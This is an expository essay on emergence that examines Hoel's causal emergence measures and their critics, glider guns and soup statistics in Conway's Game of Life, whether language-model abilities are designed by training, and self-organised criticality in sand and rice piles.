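A state's row lists the probabilities of moving from it to each state, and the average row is the mean of all the rows. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the state's row is from the average row. It is the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all possible next states, where p is the next state's probability in the state's own row and q is its probability in the average row.

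In the four-state chain, states 1, 2 and 3 shuffle at random among themselves and state 4 stays put. The average row is 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4. The calculation then goes as follows:

- For states 1, 2 and 3, D is 3 × (1/3) × log₂(4/3), which is 0.415 bits.
- For state 4, D is 1 × log₂ 4, which is 2 bits.
- The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, so the micro-level has 0.81 bits.

For a macro-level, Hoel treats setting the system to a macro-state as setting it to each of the micro-states inside equally often. Grouped as {1,2,3},{4}, the chain has two macro-states that never change. Their rows are 1, 0 and 0, 1, the average row is 1/2, 1/2, and both divergences are 1 bit. The macro-level therefore has 1 bit, more than the micro-level. The same method gives these values for some of the other groupings:

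```
grouping              effective information

{1},{2},{3},{4}       0.81 bits
{1,2},{3},{4}         0.92 bits
{1,2,3},{4}           1.00 bits
{1,2},{3,4}           0.08 bits
{1,2,3,4}             0 bits
```

None of the 15 groupings scores higher than {1,2,3},{4}. Six of them are lumpable, and this measure ranks one of those six above the other five without anyone having to say what they want to predict.

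The macro-level can score higher because effective information is the product of two factors. One is log₂ n, the most information that n states could carry. The other, which Hoel calls effectiveness, is the fraction of that maximum the system achieves. Grouping states always lowers the maximum, here from 2 bits to 1. In this example it also raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1, so the product increases.

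Grouping can raise effective information even in a deterministic system. Hoel's example is a network of six logic gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. Many states of the network lead to the same next state, so the present state is less informative than it could be, and grouping raises the effective information from 2.43 bits to 3. But if every state leads with certainty to a different next state, the effectiveness is already 1 and no grouping can improve on the micro-level. The red and blue lamps are such a system. Their four joint states have 2 bits of effective information and each lamp by itself has 1, so the measure ranks the micro-level first.

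### Two different experiments

The extra 0.19 bits in the four-state chain come from a change in the experiment. Setting all four micro-states equally often puts the system in {1,2,3} three-quarters of the time. Setting the two macro-states equally often puts it there half the time and in state 4 the other half, which gives states 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/6 each and state 4 a probability of 1/2.

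Nothing prevents anyone from using those probabilities at the micro-level too. The average row is then also 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2. For states 1, 2 and 3 the divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit, and for state 4 it is log₂ 2 again, so the weighted average is 1 bit. Going the other way, equal probabilities over the micro-states give the macro-states 3/4 and 1/4, and the macro-level then has only 0.81 bits:

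```
probabilities of states 1 to 4    micro-level    {1,2,3},{4}

1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4                0.81 bits      0.81 bits
1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2                1.00 bits      1.00 bits
```

The micro and macro levels have equal values within each row. Causal emergence appears only when someone compares the micro-level value in the top row with the macro-level value in the bottom row.

A general theorem, the data-processing inequality, guarantees that a macro-level can never score higher when both levels share one distribution. Let X be the present micro-state and Y the next one, and let U and V be the macro-states to which they belong. With a shared distribution, effective information becomes ordinary mutual information, the number of bits that one variable carries about another. The proof has two steps:

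1. Anyone who knows X also knows U, so X carries all the information that U carries about V, and perhaps more. Hence I(X;V) is at least I(U;V).
2. Anyone who knows Y also knows V, so by the same reasoning I(X;Y) is at least I(X;V).

So the macro-level's I(U;V) can equal I(X;Y), as in the table, but can't exceed it. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2022), which Hoel co-wrote, likewise acknowledges that compressing a source can never produce an overall gain of information.

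The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He wrote that the distribution over the macro-states should come from adding up the probabilities of the micro-states, as the theorem assumes. Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence*, on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, that Aaronson had misunderstood the theory.

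Hoel openly acknowledges the change of distribution. He says that moving to a macro-level "warps" the distribution of interventions, and compares this with Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Suppose a sender uses the chain as a channel by setting its current state, and a receiver reads its state at the next tick. A sender who treats all four states as separate signals can try to send two bits per tick, but states 1, 2 and 3 get confused with one another. A sender who uses only two signals, "one of 1, 2 or 3" and "4", sends one bit per tick without errors. Hoel's twelve-bit message takes 6 ticks in the four-signal code, with a high probability of errors, and 12 ticks in the two-signal code, with none. The channel's capacity, Shannon's term for the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, is 1 bit per tick.

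The analogy is correct, but it counts against the idea that the macro-level has something the micro-level lacks. Capacity is the maximum over all input distributions, and anyone can calculate it from the micro-level table alone. A sender who uses only states 1 and 4, equally often, also gets 1 bit per tick without grouping anything. Coarse-graining is one way to find a good distribution, and Hoel describes others, such as leaving noisy states out of the model.

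### When the grouped states behave differently

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object to the averaging as well as to the equal probabilities. Their concern is easiest to see in a system with three states:

```
from     to 1    to 2    to 3

 1       0.8     0.2     0
 2       0.7     0.1     0.2
 3       0       0       1
```

The micro-level has 0.73 bits of effective information. The grouping {1,2},{3} has 0.76, the most of any grouping, so by this measure states 1 and 2 should be merged. But the probability of moving directly to state 3 is 0 from state 1 and 0.2 from state 2. The macro-level table replaces both probabilities with their average, 0.1, which is wrong for both states.

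Eberhardt and Lee call interventions on such a macro-state ambiguous. They borrow the example of total cholesterol, which combines two kinds with different effects on heart disease. The question of what raising total cholesterol does to the heart is incomplete, because the answer depends on which kind goes up. Hoel's procedure gives an answer by assuming equal parts of each. Eberhardt and Lee see no reason for that assumption, and think that a macro-state should count as a cause only if the differences among its micro-states hardly matter to the effect.

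The averages also give inconsistent results over more than one tick. If we use the macro-level table twice, the probability of going from {1,2} to {3} within two ticks is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. If we run the micro-level for two ticks, starting equally often from states 1 and 2, and only then group the states, the probability is 0.13. The numbers differ because after one tick most of the systems still in {1,2} are in state 1, which can't lead directly to 3, whereas the macro-level table assumes an even split at every tick. In Eberhardt and Lee's own example, even the choice of states to merge depends on whether one groups them before or after combining the ticks. A macro-level description of this sort therefore depends partly on how often somebody measures the system.

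Their other objection is that Hoel's measure adds the equal probabilities to the system. A channel's capacity is what a sender could achieve with the best choice of inputs, and a sender who chooses worse inputs achieves less. Similarly, Hoel's measure shows what a system would do under an ideal set of interventions, and whether anything in nature intervenes like that is an empirical question. Hoel had anticipated the worry that an experimenter forces causal emergence on a system, and answered that nature itself may act on a system with statistical regularities, some of which may match a macro-level description. That is possible, but someone would have to find such regularities in each case, because the transition table doesn't contain them.

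The philosopher Joe Dewhurst reached a related conclusion in 2021. He accepted that an intervention described at the macro-level can be more informative than one described at the micro-level, but argued that this supports only epistemic emergence, which concerns what an investigator learns. The two-by-two table seems to support his view. An investigator who can only choose between equal probabilities over four states and equal probabilities over two has a good reason to choose the two, but the chain behaves the same way in either experiment.

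### Why use equal probabilities at all?

Hoel has a reasonable argument against using the observed frequencies of states. If a light has always been on, the records don't show what its switch does, even though the switch controls it perfectly. To find out, we have to consider both positions. He adds that nobody weights the positions by the number of atomic arrangements that make up "up" and "down". He concludes that each level should have its own experiment, with its states set equally often, as in a randomised trial.

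The light switch shows that causal questions call for interventions, but not that the interventions must be equally frequent. Whether a medical trial gives a drug to half of its patients or to a fifth, the expected difference in recovery rates between the treated and the untreated is the same. But the number of bits that treatment carries about recovery changes, because it depends on the proportion of patients who received the drug. The comparison with a trial therefore supports measuring the difference that a cause makes, but it gives no special support to a quantity that changes with the proportion treated.

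Defenders of the result also argue that it doesn't depend on effective information in particular. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, examined more than a dozen measures of causation from several fields and found that all of them could be higher at a macro-level, under many assumptions about how to apply them. Effective information was the most conservative. This answers the objection that the effect is a quirk of one formula, but it doesn't by itself answer Aaronson's objection, because the measures may share a weakness as well as a feature.

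### The revised theory

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) changes both the measure and the question. Hoel acknowledges two problems with the original version: it relied on effective information with equal probabilities, and it singled out just one level when many systems seem to work at several. The new version starts from two simpler ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause is sufficient for an effect to the extent that it makes the effect probable, and necessary to the extent that the effect would be improbable without it.

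His example is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature is necessary for that reading, but the exact state of all the air particles in the room is not, since countless other states would have produced the same reading. This is a good reason to cite the temperature as the cause, but it depends on having picked a coarse effect. Eberhardt and Lee make the point with a penalty kick. A rough description of the kick is enough to tell whether the ball goes left or right, but not exactly where it crosses the line. They suggest choosing the grain of the cause separately from that of the effect, whereas Hoel uses one grouping for both.

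To score whole levels, Hoel uses averages based on entropy. The entropy of a list of probabilities is 0 if one outcome is certain and log₂ n if n outcomes are equally likely. Then:

- Determinism is 1 minus the average entropy of the rows, divided by log₂ n. It is high when each state has a predictable result.
- Degeneracy is 1 minus the entropy of the average row, divided by log₂ n. It is high when many states lead to the same result.
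- The score of a level is its determinism minus its degeneracy.

This score is the old effectiveness, which is effective information divided by log₂ n. Hoel then follows a path from the micro-level through increasingly coarse groupings and credits each with what it adds to the score. For the four-state chain, the path from single states through {1,2},{3},{4} to {1,2,3},{4} has scores of 0.41, 0.58 and 1. The first grouping adds 0.17 and the second adds 0.42. The micro-level keeps its 0.41, so Hoel doesn't have to choose one level as the right one. Hoel also measures how evenly a system's gains are spread over such a path, and calls a system more complex if they are spread over many levels.

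That addresses the complaint about a single level. Hoel also says that the new theory no longer needs equal probabilities at each level, because gains can appear even when the macro-level distribution comes directly from the micro-level one. The four-state chain shows such a gain. With all four micro-states equally likely, both levels carry 0.81 bits, but dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives the micro-level a score of 0.41, while dividing by log₂ 2 = 1 gives the macro-level 0.81.

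But by the data-processing inequality, the macro-level still carries no more information than the micro-level. Its score is higher because the divisor is smaller. In Hoel's own example, eight states are split into two blocks of four, and each state moves to any state in its own block with equal probability. The effective information is 1 bit for both the eight states and the two blocks, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory. Hoel regards this as a failure that the revised theory corrects, because the score rises from 1/3 for the states to 1 for the blocks.

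When all the states of a level are equally likely, this score equals Shalizi and Moore's efficiency, the share of the information in the present state that helps predict the future. A description that predicts as much with one bit as another does with three is clearly better for many purposes. Hoel claims more than this. He contrasts his theory with "mere compression", offers it as an answer to Kim's exclusion argument, and holds that macro-levels contribute additional causal power. But in both examples the micro-level table already fixes the probability of every later state. Grouping only discards detail that makes no difference to which group comes next, so Kim could accept all the arithmetic and keep his conclusion.

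Hoel answers the complaint about averages with a consistency check. He imagines a walker starting at each state, follows its probabilities for five ticks at both levels, and discards any grouping for which the two levels' probabilities differ. This excludes {1,2},{3} in the three-state example. Lumpable groupings pass, since grouping the states before running the model gives the same result as grouping them afterward. The journal version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026), keeps both this check and the equal probabilities.

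Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend the method from one path to all possible groupings. They credit a grouping only if it scores higher than every finer grouping from which it can be built. In a system of five states, five of the 52 groupings pass, and the largest contribution comes from the one that separates a source, a two-state cycle and a pair of sinks. In the four-state chain, five of the 15 groupings pass. These are all the lumpable groupings except the one that merges all four states. Jansma and Hoel also show how to build systems in which only one chosen macro-level adds anything.

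However, Jansma and Hoel drop the check for consistency. They report that it made no significant difference to their results, but don't show the data. It does matter in the three-state example, where {1,2},{3} scores 0.76 against 0.46 for the micro-level. Without the check, this grouping counts as a real contribution, although its table gives the wrong answer after two ticks. They also state that the revised theory answers earlier mathematical criticisms. It does answer the criticism that emergence appears only with equal probabilities, but the objection about averages applies again once inconsistent groupings are allowed.

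### Levels that run like software

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger, Luppi and colleagues (2024) take a rival approach that doesn't rank levels. They look for macro-levels that are closed, meaning roughly that the macro-level's own past predicts its future as well as the micro-level's past would. Like Abbott, they use software as the model. For example, someone who knows a spreadsheet's numbers and formulas can't predict its total any better by measuring the voltages in a working chip.

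A lumpable grouping is closed in this sense regardless of the probabilities of the starting states, which avoids the dispute over which experiment to perform. But all six lumpable groupings of the four-state chain qualify, including the one that puts all four states together, and so do both lamps.

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a macro-level is a valid summary of the micro-level, not that it contributes anything causally. He is right that closure doesn't measure causal contribution, and the single lump is a valid but useless summary. But if his own measure of contribution largely measures economy, the two approaches are less opposed than he suggests. One could use closure to decide which macro-levels give correct predictions, then use a measure such as his to find the economical ones.

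Any such ranking still depends on the list of micro-states. Jansma and Hoel assume that the micro-level is well defined and that all its probabilities are known. Suppose a better instrument shows that state 4 of the chain was really three states, which shuffle at random among themselves just as 1, 2 and 3 do. The chain now has six micro-states in two blocks of three. The effective information of the micro-level rises from 0.81 bits to 1, the same as for the two blocks, so causal emergence in the original sense disappears. The gain on the revised measure rises slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61. The two macro-states behave exactly as before, and the grouping is still lumpable.

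Once the micro-states, the probabilities of the interventions and the divisor are fixed, arithmetic determines the ranking of levels, and an observer can get it wrong. When nobody knows a physical system's finest states, a high score is evidence that a macro-level description is more efficient than the particular finer description it was compared with, but not that the level has a special status in nature.

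## Designed and natural examples

Jansma and Hoel can build a system around one chosen macro-level, but that doesn't show how often such systems occur without being designed. The same doubt applies to the glider gun, the best-known example from the Game of Life.

### How people found the gun

Conway experimented for a long time before he settled on the rule for Life. According to Gardner's *Wheels, Life, and Other Mathematical Amusements*, Conway wanted no starting pattern to have a simple proof that it grows without limit. He also wanted some patterns that seem to grow without limit, and some simple ones that change for a long time before they vanish, settle or repeat. He conjectured that no finite pattern really does grow without limit, and in 1970 Gardner announced that Conway would pay $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this by the end of the year. Gardner also mentioned that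 a gun, or a "puffer train" that moves and leaves debris behind, would disprove the conjecture, so people were looking for guns before anyone knew whether the rule allowed one.

Six members of the Artificial Intelligence Project at MIT won the prize that November. Bill Gosper found the gun with a program that his colleague Michael Speciner had written to display patterns on an oscilloscope. Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, describes where the gun's parts came from. People running the R pentomino noticed a shape at tick 785 and named it the queen bee. It behaves in an orderly way for a while and then breaks up, but with two blocks in the right places it shuttles back and forth forever. When two shuttling queen bees keep colliding, they produce a glider every 30 ticks.

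The gun's main part therefore appeared in a run that nobody had designed to produce it, but people arranged the parts to make the gun. Wolfram calls the gun the first major Life structure that people found at least partly by construction.

### What turns up on random boards

Gliders form without such help. The first one appeared 69 ticks into a run of the R pentomino. Robert Wainwright, who published an early newsletter about Life, scattered 4,800 live cells at random over a square of 120 by 120 cells. Within 450 ticks, 42 gliders had formed, though none lasted long.

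Catagolue, a project that Adam Goucher founded in 2015, now provides much larger counts. Volunteers' computers fill a 16-by-16 square of cells at random, run the pattern until it settles, and upload a list of the objects left. Life enthusiasts call these random starting patterns soups. By 10 March 2025, Catagolue had results from about 319 trillion soups without built-in symmetry. These soups had left nearly 7 quadrillion objects, or about 22 per soup, of 542,283 different types.

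Gliders appear in most soups, according to *Natural*, a page of the enthusiasts' encyclopedia LifeWiki. But Gosper's gun had not appeared in any as of March 2025. The table compares some other patterns with gliders. Its spaceships are larger moving patterns, and their figures come from LifeWiki's *List of natural spaceships*, which uses counts from October 2022.

```
pattern                       frequency compared with gliders

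lightweight spaceship         about 1 for every 680
block-laying switch engine    about 1 for every 230,000
Coe ship                      about 1 for every 3.6 trillion
Gosper glider gun             none found
```

The figure for the switch engine is an estimate based on LifeWiki's rarity scale, where each step halves the frequency. Gliders have a grade of 1.8 and the switch engine has 19.6, a difference of 17.8 steps, so the switch engine is about 230,000 (2 to the power of 17.8) times rarer.

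Finding no guns puts a rough limit on how common they can be. If one soup in 100 trillion produced a gun, 319 trillion soups would produce about three on average, and the chance of getting none would be about 4 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, at least for soups of this size. LifeWiki's *Gosper glider gun* records that a variant of the gun appeared in November 2022, but only in a soup that the searchers had made symmetric. Symmetry helps because any part that forms in one place also forms in the matching places.

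Random boards also produce counterexamples to Conway's conjecture. The most common pattern from random starts that grows without limit is the block-laying switch engine, which travels diagonally and, according to LifeWiki's *Block-laying switch engine*, leaves eight new blocks behind it every 288 ticks. The next most common, described in LifeWiki's *Glider-producing switch engine*, leaves debris and also emits a glider every 384 ticks. Enthusiasts class it as a puffer rather than a gun because it moves. Random boards therefore produce patterns that emit gliders forever, but they have not produced a stationary one like Gosper's, so whether they produce guns depends on whether a gun must be stationary.

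### Permitted or produced?

Critics can use these counts to argue that designed examples say little about nature:

1. A designed pattern shows that the rules permit a behaviour.
2. To show that the rules tend to produce it, one needs to know how often it arises from starts that nobody chose for the purpose.
3. For guns, and for the logic gates and computers that people have made out of guns, the answer seems to be almost never.
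4. So these patterns are weak evidence that natural systems organise themselves in such ways.

Some Life patterns, called Gardens of Eden, are an even more extreme case. They have no possible predecessor, so a designer can place one on the board at the start of a run, but the rule can never produce it. Roger Banks found the first one in 1971, inside a rectangle of 9 by 33 cells. The gun, however, can form from simpler patterns. Wainwright supplied Gardner with printouts in which 13 gliders crash and form a gun, and people later found a way to do it with eight.

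Wolfram's survey of recorded Life structures also shows that a collection of designs can give a poor idea of what usually happens in Life. The most common component of these structures is the "eater", a stable pattern of seven cells that can absorb a glider and repair itself. Eaters are useful to builders, but they rarely form from random starts.

Critics could say that even the glider is partly a designed example, because Conway designed the rule. A rule like Life's determines whether a cell will be live or dead from its current state and its number of live neighbours, which ranges from zero to eight. That gives 2 × 9 = 18 cases with two possible outcomes each, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rules of this kind. Conway rejected rules under which patterns grew too fast or died too quickly. The frequency of gliders in soups therefore shows what his rule tends to produce, not what simple rules do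 in general. Wolfram thinks Life is nothing special, since many rules mix lasting structures with irregular activity. If he is right, Conway's choice matters less, but those rules could still be a small share of the 262,144.

#### When possibility is enough

One reply is that some claims are only about what is possible. A single gun refutes Conway's conjecture, however rare guns are. Likewise, the proof that no single procedure can predict the fate of every Life pattern requires only that a computer be possible in Life. A gun is also a good counterexample to the claim that a rule about counting neighbours could never support a machine.

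This reply is correct, but it doesn't extend to claims about tendencies. A gun that somebody assembled on purpose is at best an analogy for the claim that matter can form self-maintaining structures. It doesn't support the claim that matter tends to form them.

#### Larger boards and longer runs

Another reply is that the census used tiny soups. According to LifeWiki, there is no precise measure of how natural a pattern is, because people can disagree about what "random" should mean. On an infinite board filled at random, every finite pattern appears somewhere. Gosper's gun fits in a box of 36 by 9 cells, so for it to be present at the start with a border of dead cells, all 38 × 11 = 418 cells must have the right state. If half the cells on the board are live, the chance of this at any given position is 1 in 2⁴¹⁸, or about 1 in 10¹²⁶. A big enough board will still have some guns, and an even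 bigger one will have guns with enough empty space around them to keep working for a while.

This argument works for any finite pattern. The same board also contains Gardens of Eden and live cells that spell out English sentences. Saying that guns exist somewhere on an infinite random board is therefore hardly more informative than saying that they are possible. A rate would be more useful, such as the number of guns that form per million cells in a thousand ticks.

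How common a pattern is can change over time. Suppose only one cell in a hundred is live at the start. A glider can come from five live cells, while the smallest patterns that LifeWiki's *Infinite growth* lists as growing without limit have ten. Each extra cell makes a pattern about a hundred times rarer, so gliders at first outnumber patterns of unlimited growth by roughly 10 billion to one, if we ignore how many arrangements of the cells would work. Then the gliders start to hit other objects. Nick Gotts studied how increasingly complex patterns could arise in this way from random starts. *Miscellaneous topics in Conway's Game of Life*, a blog about unfinished Life projects, mentions an early result, a recipe in which 53 gliders, arriving one after another, build a block-laying switch engine.

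So a count taken soon after the start may be too low. However, a longer run also leaves more time for patterns to be destroyed. Making Gosper's gun takes eight well-aimed gliders, and two can destroy it. Gardner also describes streams of gliders whose collisions produced debris that flew back and destroyed the guns. Whether guns would become more or less common in the long run on a very large board seems to be an open question.

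#### Selection instead of a designer

The best reply is that living things evolved rather than arising directly from random starts. A bacterium would be extremely improbable if its atoms had to fall into place all at once. But once things copy themselves with small variations, and the better copiers leave more copies, improvements can accumulate over many generations. The frequency of guns in random soups is therefore the wrong comparison for anything that evolved.

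Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, describes a model that evolves starting patterns, or seeds, for Life. Pairs of seeds compete in the Immigration Game, a two-player version of Life, and their results determine their fitness. The program can arrive at effective patterns that nobody drew, but it does the selecting from outside the board, and a person chose the contest. The experiment shows that selection can replace a person who arranges cells by hand, but not that selection would begin on a Life board left alone.

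Conway argued that on a large enough random board, self-copying patterns would arise by chance, collisions would mutate them, and those best suited to survive would last longest. He considered it "probable" that intelligent animals would eventually populate parts of the board. Gardner preferred the word "possible", which seems to fit the evidence better. A pattern that kept copying itself successfully would grow without limit, and the only naturally occurring patterns with unlimited growth that LifeWiki reports are switch engines. The appeal to selection is a good defence of examples from biology, but glider guns don't illustrate selection.

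### Design, observation, surprise

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in programs and robots, often have to decide whether something they built themselves shows emergence. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a kind of certification mark that the field could use while it had no formal definition. A system earns it by meeting three conditions:

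- **Design.** Someone built the system by describing local interactions between its parts in one language, L1.
- **Observation.** An observer who knows the design fully describes the behaviour of the whole over time in another language, L2.
- **Surprise.** The observer cannot easily see how the interactions described in L1 produce the behaviour described in L2.

The designer and the observer can be the same person, as Conway could have been in November 1970. He had written a rule about live cells and their neighbours (L1), he could now watch a gun fire gliders (L2), and he had conjectured that no pattern could keep growing in this way.

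The test separates designing the parts from planning what the whole will do. Conway designed the rule for cells but didn't plan any glider guns. Gosper and his colleagues kept the rule and arranged cells to produce unlimited growth. The complaint about designed examples is mainly about arrangements like Gosper's, where someone had the macro-level behaviour in mind. The test doesn't exclude these, since its design condition concerns only L1. It also can't certify an ant colony as emergent, because nobody wrote down the ants' interactions in order to build one.

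A common objection is that surprise wears off. Someone who has read about the two queen bees isn't surprised when a glider comes out, but it would be odd if guns had stopped being emergent for that reader. Surprise also wears off outside Life. In long texts, the tenth most common word is very roughly a tenth as frequent as the most common, the hundredth about a hundredth as frequent, and so on. This pattern seems less like a deep fact about language once one learns that typing at random, with a space bar among the keys, produces a similar one. Wolfram found roughly the same relation among the components of recorded Life structures and saw no obvious reason for it. Perhaps someone will find a reason, and the relation will then stop being surprising too.

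Ronald and Sipper (2001) concede that people are easily surprised, "as any novice magician will attest", but reply that they judge surprise by how much effort it takes to connect the behaviour with the design. By that measure, the motion of a lone glider is hardly surprising, but the R pentomino's final state still is.

Measuring effort is better than asking people how they feel, but the effort still depends on what the observer already knows. The glider gun was hard to foresee in October 1970 and can now be explained in a paragraph. Ronald and Sipper could avoid this problem by measuring the effort that the shortest possible explanation takes, whether or not the observer knows it. Their test would then be very close to Bedau's definition and just as hard to settle by proof.

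### Abilities that come from text

Language models are hard to classify as designed or natural. Nobody sets their billions of parameters by hand, the way Gosper's group placed cells, but the parameters don't reach useful values by themselves either. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) offers a distinction that fits such cases better.

They call emergence "knowledge-out" when many simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour. Their example is quartz, which is piezoelectric, meaning that it produces a voltage when squeezed. This property comes from how silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and was not designed, learned or selected for. They call emergence "knowledge-in" when a system that adapts or learns, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, takes its structure from a complex environment that already existed. Adaptation adjusts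 each part of these systems individually, whereas all the silicon atoms in quartz obey the same laws.

The distinction also applies to the examples from the Game of Life. A glider that forms in a soup is a clear case of knowledge-out, because the rule has only 18 cases and the soup is random. A gun follows the same rule, but people had to use their knowledge of queen bees and blocks to design its starting pattern.

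Krakauer and colleagues find it slightly puzzling that engineers' products are rarely called emergent, since all engineered systems need macro-level behaviour that does not depend on irrelevant detail. They think people withhold the word because somebody designed or trained the system to behave this way. For the same reason, they would hardly call a language model's ability emergent if extensive training "programs" it into the network.

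This seems right about how people use the word, but it combines two questions that have different answers. A glider that someone drew by hand and an identical one that formed in a soup follow the same law, so if one has a good macro-level description, so does the other. A pattern's origin can't affect whether such a description fits it, but it does affect what to expect elsewhere, because only the glider from the soup is evidence that gliders form without help. Krakauer and colleagues would probably agree, since they allow for knowledge-in emergence and list ant trails and flocking birds as examples, though they also require evidence about what goes on inside the system in these cases.

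The more information about the world a language model's training text contains, the weaker the claim that an ability emerged in the network. Krakauer and colleagues consider three possibilities for what language is: a fairly complete description of the world, a mirror of the way people think, or a kind of programming language. They don't think anyone has shown which is true, but this relationship holds in each case. A sudden improvement wouldn't strengthen the claim. Nobody calls a program emergent just because it did nothing useful until someone added a missing loop.

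They also point out that neural networks are universal function approximators. Roughly, a large enough network can approximate any of a very wide range of functions, including arithmetic, as closely as one likes. This result resembles the proof that one can build a computer in Life, because it shows that suitable parameters exist but not that any process will find them. For a language model, that process is training on text.

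### Is training a kind of design?

A language model can learn addition without any developer specifying it as a goal, even though the model is trained only to predict the next word. Some of the training text contains sums, and to predict what follows "37 + 45 =" a model needs the answer. A model that assigns equal probability to all ten digits has a loss of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on each digit, while a model that can add has a loss of almost zero. Training therefore favours any mechanism that gets sums right.

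A large model that gives correct sums need not be doing addition. There are 90 × 90 = 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, and the model could memorise them. With three-digit numbers there are 810,000, and learning a method becomes a much more efficient way to lower the loss. Krakauer and colleagues warn that nobody has conclusively ruled out that the abilities people call emergent come from memorised data or other shortcuts.

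Next-word training is more like Turney's contests than Gosper's construction, because people choose the score and the material, and an automatic process keeps whatever does well. Developers often don't design these abilities, if "design" means intending the particular result. But if a process can design a result just by favouring it, then training does design them, and arithmetic in a language model is quite unlike the piezoelectricity of quartz.

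The text also reflects more human intention than this comparison suggests. People wrote arithmetic textbooks so that readers would learn to add, whereas soil and weather don't exist to teach ants anything. Much human writing is meant to teach the same skills that researchers later test for. Some researchers use "emergent" for abilities that a model was not explicitly trained to have, and Krakauer and colleagues cite papers that do so for numerical, analogical and legal reasoning. But "not explicitly trained" may mean only that nobody prepared a special set of legal exercises, and the training text could still include lawyers' arguments. When developers go on to train a model on examples of people's instructions and good responses, the abilities they aim for are designed by any ordinary standard.

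The strongest candidates for undesigned abilities are those that would not have helped to predict any of the training text. Researchers could look for them by training two models of the same size and removing from one model's text every passage that uses the ability. If both models ended up with the ability, it did not depend on those passages. This experiment would be expensive for a large model, and researchers would struggle to be sure they had found every such passage, particularly if they were outsiders who didn't know what was in the text. Training on a related ability might also produce the one being tested, as practice with subtraction might help with addition. Without such experiments, the fact that nobody asked for an ability is poor evidence that training did not favour it.

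## From simulations to natural systems

Even when a pattern forms in a simulation without anyone arranging it, it takes a further step to conclude that nature forms the same pattern in the same way. This transfer, from the model to the system that the model stands for, has a simple form:

1. In a model, the local rules R produce a pattern P.
2. A natural system shows P.
3. So the natural system produces P by rules like R.

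The conclusion doesn't follow, because other rules may produce P too. A rule like Conway's, for example, has to cover 18 cases, but eight of them never arise with a lone glider. The glider has only five live cells, so no dead cell can have six, seven or eight live neighbours, and no live cell can have five or more. Every live cell also has at least one live neighbour. Changing the outcome in any of these eight cases doesn't alter the glider's path, so someone who watches a lone glider can't tell Conway's rule from 255 others.

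Observing P is still evidence, because it eliminates the rules that can't produce it. If ten rules seemed equally likely beforehand and four of them never give P, the probability of each of the other six rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent. May accepted a limited inference of this kind from cellular automata to nature. He thought that snowflakes, crystals and sea shells do add material in ways that resemble a cellular automaton. But he refused to conclude that the universe is one, because the phenomena Wolfram had studied were at least 25 orders of magnitude away from the Planck scale, where the basic rules might operate.

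Shalizi points out in his notebook that scientists typically invent a micro-level theory (R) to explain a macro-level pattern (P) that they have already seen. If they kept adjusting R until it produced P, that match is not a test of R.

### Sand and rice

In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed a model of a sandpile. A common version uses a grid of cells, each with a number that can stand for the amount of sand there or, as *Self-organized criticality* explains, for the slope. Grains arrive one at a time. A cell with four or more grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains that cross the edge leave the system. Here is a small board before and after one extra grain lands on the middle cell:

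```
before     after

3 3 3      1 3 1
3 3 3      3 0 3
3 3 3      1 3 1
```

The middle cell topples, which gives each of its four neighbours a fourth grain. They topple in turn, overloading the corners and refilling the middle. The avalanche stops after ten topplings, and 12 grains have fallen off the edge. Another grain on the middle cell would then cause no toppling.

On a large board, avalanches of every size occur, and in simulations their sizes roughly follow a power law: the probability of size s is proportional to s^−τ, where τ is a constant. If τ is 1.2, an avalanche of 20 topplings is 2.3 times rarer than one of 10, and one of 20,000 is 2.3 times rarer than one of 10,000, so there is no typical size. Physicists knew this behaviour from critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Somebody has to set the temperature to bring a magnet to its critical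 point, but the sandpile reaches its own by itself, because grains pile up where the slope is too shallow and avalanches flatten it where it is too steep. Bak and his colleagues called this self-organised criticality, and others later applied the idea to many other systems, including river networks.

Laboratory experiments on sandpiles have given mixed results, according to Manna in *Sandpile Models of Self-Organized Criticality*. Small piles look almost critical, but large avalanches dominate as the pile gets bigger, a pattern that *Breakdown of Self-Organized Criticality* tries to reproduce with two modified models. A likely reason, mentioned in the review *Patterns and Collective Behavior in Granular Media*, is that real sand has two critical angles, a steeper one at which it starts to slide and a shallower one at which it stops. A big pile can therefore build up to the first, collapse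 to the second and begin again. Moving grains have momentum, which helps keep a slide going, but grains in the sandpile model have none.

In *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (1996), Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues replaced the sand with rice, which they dropped slowly into the narrow gap between two vertical glass plates. The pile showed self-organised criticality with long grains but not with rounder ones. *Stretched exponentials and power laws in granular avalanching* reports that long grains tended to slide together in clusters and gave a power law, while rounder grains gave a stretched exponential, a distribution in which very large avalanches are much rarer. In Amaral's (1996) summary of the explanation, long grains have more friction and more ways to pack, which cancels the effects of inertia. Frette and colleagues concluded that self-organised criticality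 is less universal than its inventors had supposed and depends on exactly how a system loses energy.

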